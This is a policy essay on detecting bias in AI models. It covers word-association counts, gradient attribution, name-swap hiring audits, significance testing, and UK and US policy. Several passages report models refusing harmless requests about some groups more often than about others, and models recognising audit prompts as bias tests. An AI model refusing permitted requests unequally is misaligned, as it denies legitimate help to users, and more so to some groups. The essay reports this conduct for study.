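The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology suggested that AISI might develop techniques for finding bias in training data. Models learn from text that people wrote, so they may pick up people's prejudices and apply them to job applicants or patients. But "bias" has several meanings, and a tool that finds one kind can easily miss another.

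### What bias means to a regulator

The simplest meaning of bias is a skewed association in data. If "nurse" appears with "she" far more often than with "he", the text links nursing with women. That link may reflect prejudice or accurately record who does the job.

Bias can also mean treating similar cases differently, as when a model shortlists one applicant and rejects another whose CV is identical except for the name. Or it can mean making mistakes more often about one group than another. For example, a hiring tool might wrongly reject 20% of qualified older applicants but only 10% of qualified younger ones. This can happen even if the tool isn't given applicants' ages.

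Britain's Equality Act 2010 forbids employers and service providers from treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, so it covers an applicant treated worse because their name suggests their race or sex. It also forbids practices that put a group at a particular disadvantage, unless they are a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Unequal error rates can therefore be unlawful, but an employer may be able to justify them. The Act doesn't cover a skewed word association by itself, because the association harms nobody until someone uses the model.

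Equal error rates can conflict with another reasonable idea of fairness, that approval should be equally reliable for each group. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group A are qualified, but only 20 of 100 in group B. A tool accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in both groups, so its error rates are equal. It accepts 50 people from group A, of whom 40 (80%) are qualified, and 32 from group B, of whom 16 (50%) are. When the share of qualified applicants differs between groups, no useful tool that sometimes accepts unqualified people can equalise both the error rates and the reliability of approval, so a regulator has to decide which measures matter.

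### Counting which words appear together

The usual way to find a skewed association is to count:

1. Choose two words or sets of words, such as "nurse" and the female pronouns.
2. Count the sentences that contain each, and the sentences that contain both.
3. Work out how many sentences would contain both if the words had nothing to do with each other.
4. Divide the actual number by that expected number, and take the logarithm to base 2.

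The result is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. For words *x* and *y*,

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log₂ [ p(*x*, *y*) / (p(*x*) × p(*y*)) ].

Suppose that out of a million sentences, 2,000 contain "nurse", 200,000 contain a female pronoun, and 1,000 contain both. A fifth of all sentences contain a female pronoun, so if the two were unrelated, we would expect a fifth of the "nurse" sentences, or 400, to contain one. The actual number is 2.5 times that, so the score is log₂(2.5), or about 1.3. A score of 0 would mean no association, and each additional point means the pair is twice as common relative to chance.

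One score is hard to interpret without a comparison. If male pronouns appear in 300,000 sentences and 300 of those contain "nurse", that is half the 600 expected by chance, so the score is −1. The score for female pronouns is about 2.3 higher, so a sentence with female pronouns is about five times as likely to contain "nurse" as a sentence with male pronouns.

Rare words can get high scores by chance. A word that occurs in only five sentences, three of them with a female pronoun, scores about 1.6, higher than "nurse". The method also doesn't account for what a sentence means, so "she said that men make good nurses" would count towards the stereotype if the software treats "nurses" and "nurse" as the same word.

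### Tracing an answer back to training examples

Counts describe a whole dataset. An investigator may instead want to know why a model gave one particular answer, such as that a man was unsuited to nursing. Searching the training data for the same wording is the easiest method, but it only finds copying. A more general method compares gradients, the adjustments calculated during training:

1. Calculate the gradient that would make the model more likely to give the answer.
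2. Calculate the gradient for each training example.
3. Multiply the two gradients number by number and add up the results. A positive total suggests that the example pushed the model towards the answer, and a negative total suggests that it pushed the model away.
4. Retrain the model without the highest-scoring examples, and see whether the answer changes.

If the answer's gradient is (3, 4), a training example with gradient (2, 1) scores 10, the dot product of the two, and one with gradient (−2, 1) scores −2. Real gradients have billions of numbers and change throughout training, so the scores only approximate an example's influence on the answer. Retraining the model without the example would test that influence directly, but retraining a frontier model for every suspicious answer would be too expensive.

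All these methods need the training data, which the leading developers don't publish and AISI has no legal right to see. Most of the research therefore uses small models with public data.

### Tests that change only a name

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can test its outputs for bias. One method comes from labour economics, where researchers sent employers matching CVs under different names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied this method to 14 models, using 24,024 pairs of applications to real American job postings. The two applicants in each pair differed only in that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

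GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, gave positive responses to White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than to Black-sounding names. An earlier field experiment had found a gap of 1.6 points among large American employers. The 13 newer models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. Most of the newer models also favoured women, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men.

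Only the pairs that got different answers reveal a preference. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers for 1,396 pairs, favoring the White-sounding name in 953 and the Black-sounding name in 443. If names made no difference, the two counts should have been roughly equal, and chance would almost never produce a gap this large. The gap is therefore real for that model and prompt. The claim that bias reversed after 2023 is weaker because the sample has only one model from 2023.

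*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models on hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Being listed first raised a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, about twice the largest group effect on the same measure, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that order matters more than group.

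The models also recognised the obvious tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave them four identical applications under different names, the models always ranked them equally, and when asked openly what the request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked candidates equally when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a racial preference, but a test with otherwise identical applications can't detect one either. When the researchers varied the quality of the applications to disguise the test, the models identified it as a bias test only 2% of the time, so a regulator should use the disguised version.

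Names are an imperfect signal too. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a name rarely indicates only one attribute, since it can also suggest a person's class or religion. A model that ignores names may still react to other cues. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites earlier research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone.

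### When a gap counts as a finding

Suppose testers send a model 1,000 prompts about one group and 1,000 about another, and it refuses 12% of the first set and 9% of the second. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 5.7. Because the interval excludes zero, the difference is statistically significant by the usual convention.

That convention is meant for a single comparison. If the testers made 20 independent comparisons and the model treated every group alike, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap. A common correction divides the 5% limit by the number of comparisons, which gives 2.5% for two. Chance alone would produce a gap of 3 points or more, in either direction, about 2.8% of the time, so this result would fail the corrected test even if the testers had made only two comparisons.

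The testers can get a more precise estimate from the same number of prompts by using matched pairs. Suppose the prompts were 1,000 templates, each written once for each group with nothing else changed. The model refused both versions of 85 templates, only the first group's version of 35, and only the second group's version of 5. The refusal rates are still 12% and 9%, but the interval for the difference shrinks to about 1.8 to 4.2 percentage points.

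Statistical significance also doesn't show that a gap matters. The regulator should decide beforehand how big a gap it cares about. If it chooses one point, the matched test shows a gap above that limit, while the unmatched test doesn't settle whether the gap exceeds it. The testers should also check that their test could have detected a gap of that size. Vohra and Ravikiran did this by planting artificial gaps in their rankings. They recovered the large ones well, but couldn't reliably tell the smallest from zero.

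Whether a model appears biased can depend even on the choice between answer rates and refusal rates. American employment regulators have long used a rule of thumb that flags a group whose selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The model answered 88% of prompts about one group and 91% about the other, a ratio of 97%, which easily passes. The same results sound much worse as refusal rates, because the model refused prompts about the first group a third more often (12% versus 9%).

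A refusal can also protect the group it concerns. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) inserted 41 groups into 800 requests for hateful or harmful text. The models, which are now old, refused most often when the target was Jews, Muslims, Mexicans or transgender people, and less often when it was men, Americans or Canadians, so the groups with lower refusal rates got less protection. *VISTA* (2026) tested models that interpret images and found that Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of requests about Asian people and 35.4% of those about Black people. If those requests were harmless, the higher rate meant worse service for Asian people.

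### Why skewed data doesn't settle how a model behaves

Associations in training data affect models. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 model versions saved at different stages of training. They used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" instead of "lazy", and recorded which one the model assigned the higher probability. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the preference for stereotypes grew fastest in the first 7% of the initial training. It was generally stronger for pairs where the pointwise mutual information (PMI) scores in the training data also favoured the stereotype.

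But the training data did not fully determine a model's bias scores. Yahia and colleagues compared ten models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their overall scores on one test varied by about 4 percentage points, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19. Changing the data also had effects that were hard to predict. Removing text from Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral on two tests, but moved race scores up on one test and down on the other. Training on a mixture of two datasets produced a higher stereotype score than training on either one alone.

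*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025), a study of speech translation, similarly found that the training data used masculine forms more often overall, but the models didn't simply give each term the gender it most often had in the data.

Yahia and colleagues found that the later training that turns a basic model into an assistant left the associations largely intact, and they conclude that developers need to reduce bias during the initial training. That may be right for associations, but their results don't show that it is true for decisions. A model can assign a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence and still treat two applicants alike, and the newer models in the hiring study did not reproduce the old preference for White-sounding names. The study by Yahia and colleagues was also limited to models with at most 13 billion parameters.

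A model can make fair hiring decisions and still have stereotyped associations. In *Guilt by Association* (2026), researchers asked nine models to guess a person's gender. The share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8% when something associated with women merely appeared in the scene. *StereoTales* (2026) found between 20 and 45 harmful stereotypes in each model's open-ended writing, many of them shared across models. A regulator should therefore use data analysis to decide what to test, and output tests in realistic conditions to decide whether a model discriminates.

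### AISI stops working on bias

According to AISI's founding paper, its early evaluations would cover biased outputs and systemic discrimination, among other subjects. In a February 2025 letter to the MP Chi Onwurah about the institute's new name, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". His department would instead deal with them through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a programme that supports new ways to tackle discrimination.

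According to Fortune (2025), Ian Hogarth, who chaired AISI, replied that it had concentrated on security since it opened. Security was the larger part of its work, but the founding paper shows that it also planned to work on bias. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" about the change.

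There is a reasonable case for AISI specialising, because few organisations can match it at testing whether a model can help build a weapon, while many universities can run a name-swap test. But AISI has since studied social questions such as how chatbots inform voters and why models flatter their users, so it could presumably have kept a small team on bias as well.

### American policy on ideological bias

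The American government has become more interested in bias, but mostly in political bias. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo by White House budget director Russell Vought, explains how agencies must apply the order. An agency must get at least a model's usage policy, its technical summary, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. It may also ask for the developer's own bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics, and ask about any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. Contracts must let the agency end the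 deal if the supplier won't correct a violation. The memo covers agency purchases, not sales to other customers, and expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

A political prompt pair works like a name-swap test. The tester might ask for a speech praising a politician from each party and compare the results. This works well when the two requests are alike. But if one party's claim is true and the other's is false, a truthful model has to treat them differently, so the order's two principles can conflict. Someone must decide which pairs count as alike, and an administration has an obvious interest in that decision.

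The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying, drafted its own AI contract clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the critics of the draft. The final version, which took effect on 19 October 2026, dropped most of the wording about "unbiased AI principles", according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Suppliers must now make "reasonable efforts" to keep answers factual and objective, and must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias.

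The clause also lets the government test a model for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and suspend its use at any time. The government therefore both tests the model and decides whether to keep using it. That's normal for a customer, but a very large one can influence products that everybody uses, without the duties to consult and hear appeals that usually bind a regulator. The Defense Department has kept closer to the original order. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that a memo of 20 October gave the department's buyers standard contract language for enforcing the principles.

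### Screening training data for biological hazards

AISI's founding paper proposed tools to analyse training data for bias "or otherwise concerning properties". AISI has since studied concerning properties other than bias. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) is an AISI study of biological models whose weights anyone can download. The researchers removed a hazardous category of data before training and compared the resulting models with unfiltered ones.

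The filtered models became worse at tasks involving the removed category and stayed about as good at others. The effect was stronger in larger models. But anyone with suitable data could restore the lost ability through further training, at modest cost. This matters because some developers have pointed to filtering as a justification for publishing weights, as AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) explains.

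An earlier study of language models by AISI, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI had more encouraging results. Stephen Casper of AISI said at the time that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after attempts at further training. The new result doesn't refute the old one, because the two studies used different kinds of model, but a regulator shouldn't accept filtering as proof of safety without testing the particular model.

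Filtering is less promising against bias than against hazardous knowledge, because stereotypes run through ordinary writing, while hazardous knowledge tends to be in identifiable specialist data. In the million-sentence example, a developer would have to delete about 750 of the 1,000 sentences that pair "nurse" with a female pronoun to bring the score to zero. That would remove more than a third of all sentences that mention nurses, and the Reddit experiment suggests that the effect on the model's other biases would be hard to predict.

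### Who should look for bias

A funding programme can produce new methods, but it doesn't give anyone the job of testing each new model. For decisions about people, that job seems to belong mainly with the regulators that already enforce the law. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the Equality Act, and sector regulators know what a loan application or a hospital referral looks like. They also have the authority, which AISI lacks, to decide which gaps matter. Since the form of a test can change its result, regulators should test the whole system as an employer or hospital uses it, including the prompt and the order of the candidates.

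Employers and software suppliers should do routine checks for bias. New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the EU AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. Courts can deal with some failures. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California allowed a class action to proceed against Workday, whose screening software allegedly discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. But a lawsuit comes only after applicants have been rejected, and they rarely have the evidence to show why.

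Employers and sector regulators cannot easily examine the training data behind a general-purpose model, and it would be wasteful for each to try, since they would all be examining the same few models. A law could require developers to open their data to one technical team, which would run the counts, build the disguised tests and share both with every regulator. AISI has the software and most of the skills needed. If ministers still want it to concentrate on security, they could put the team in the Equality and Human Rights Commission, but they would have to pay for specialists whom AISI and the developers also want to hire.
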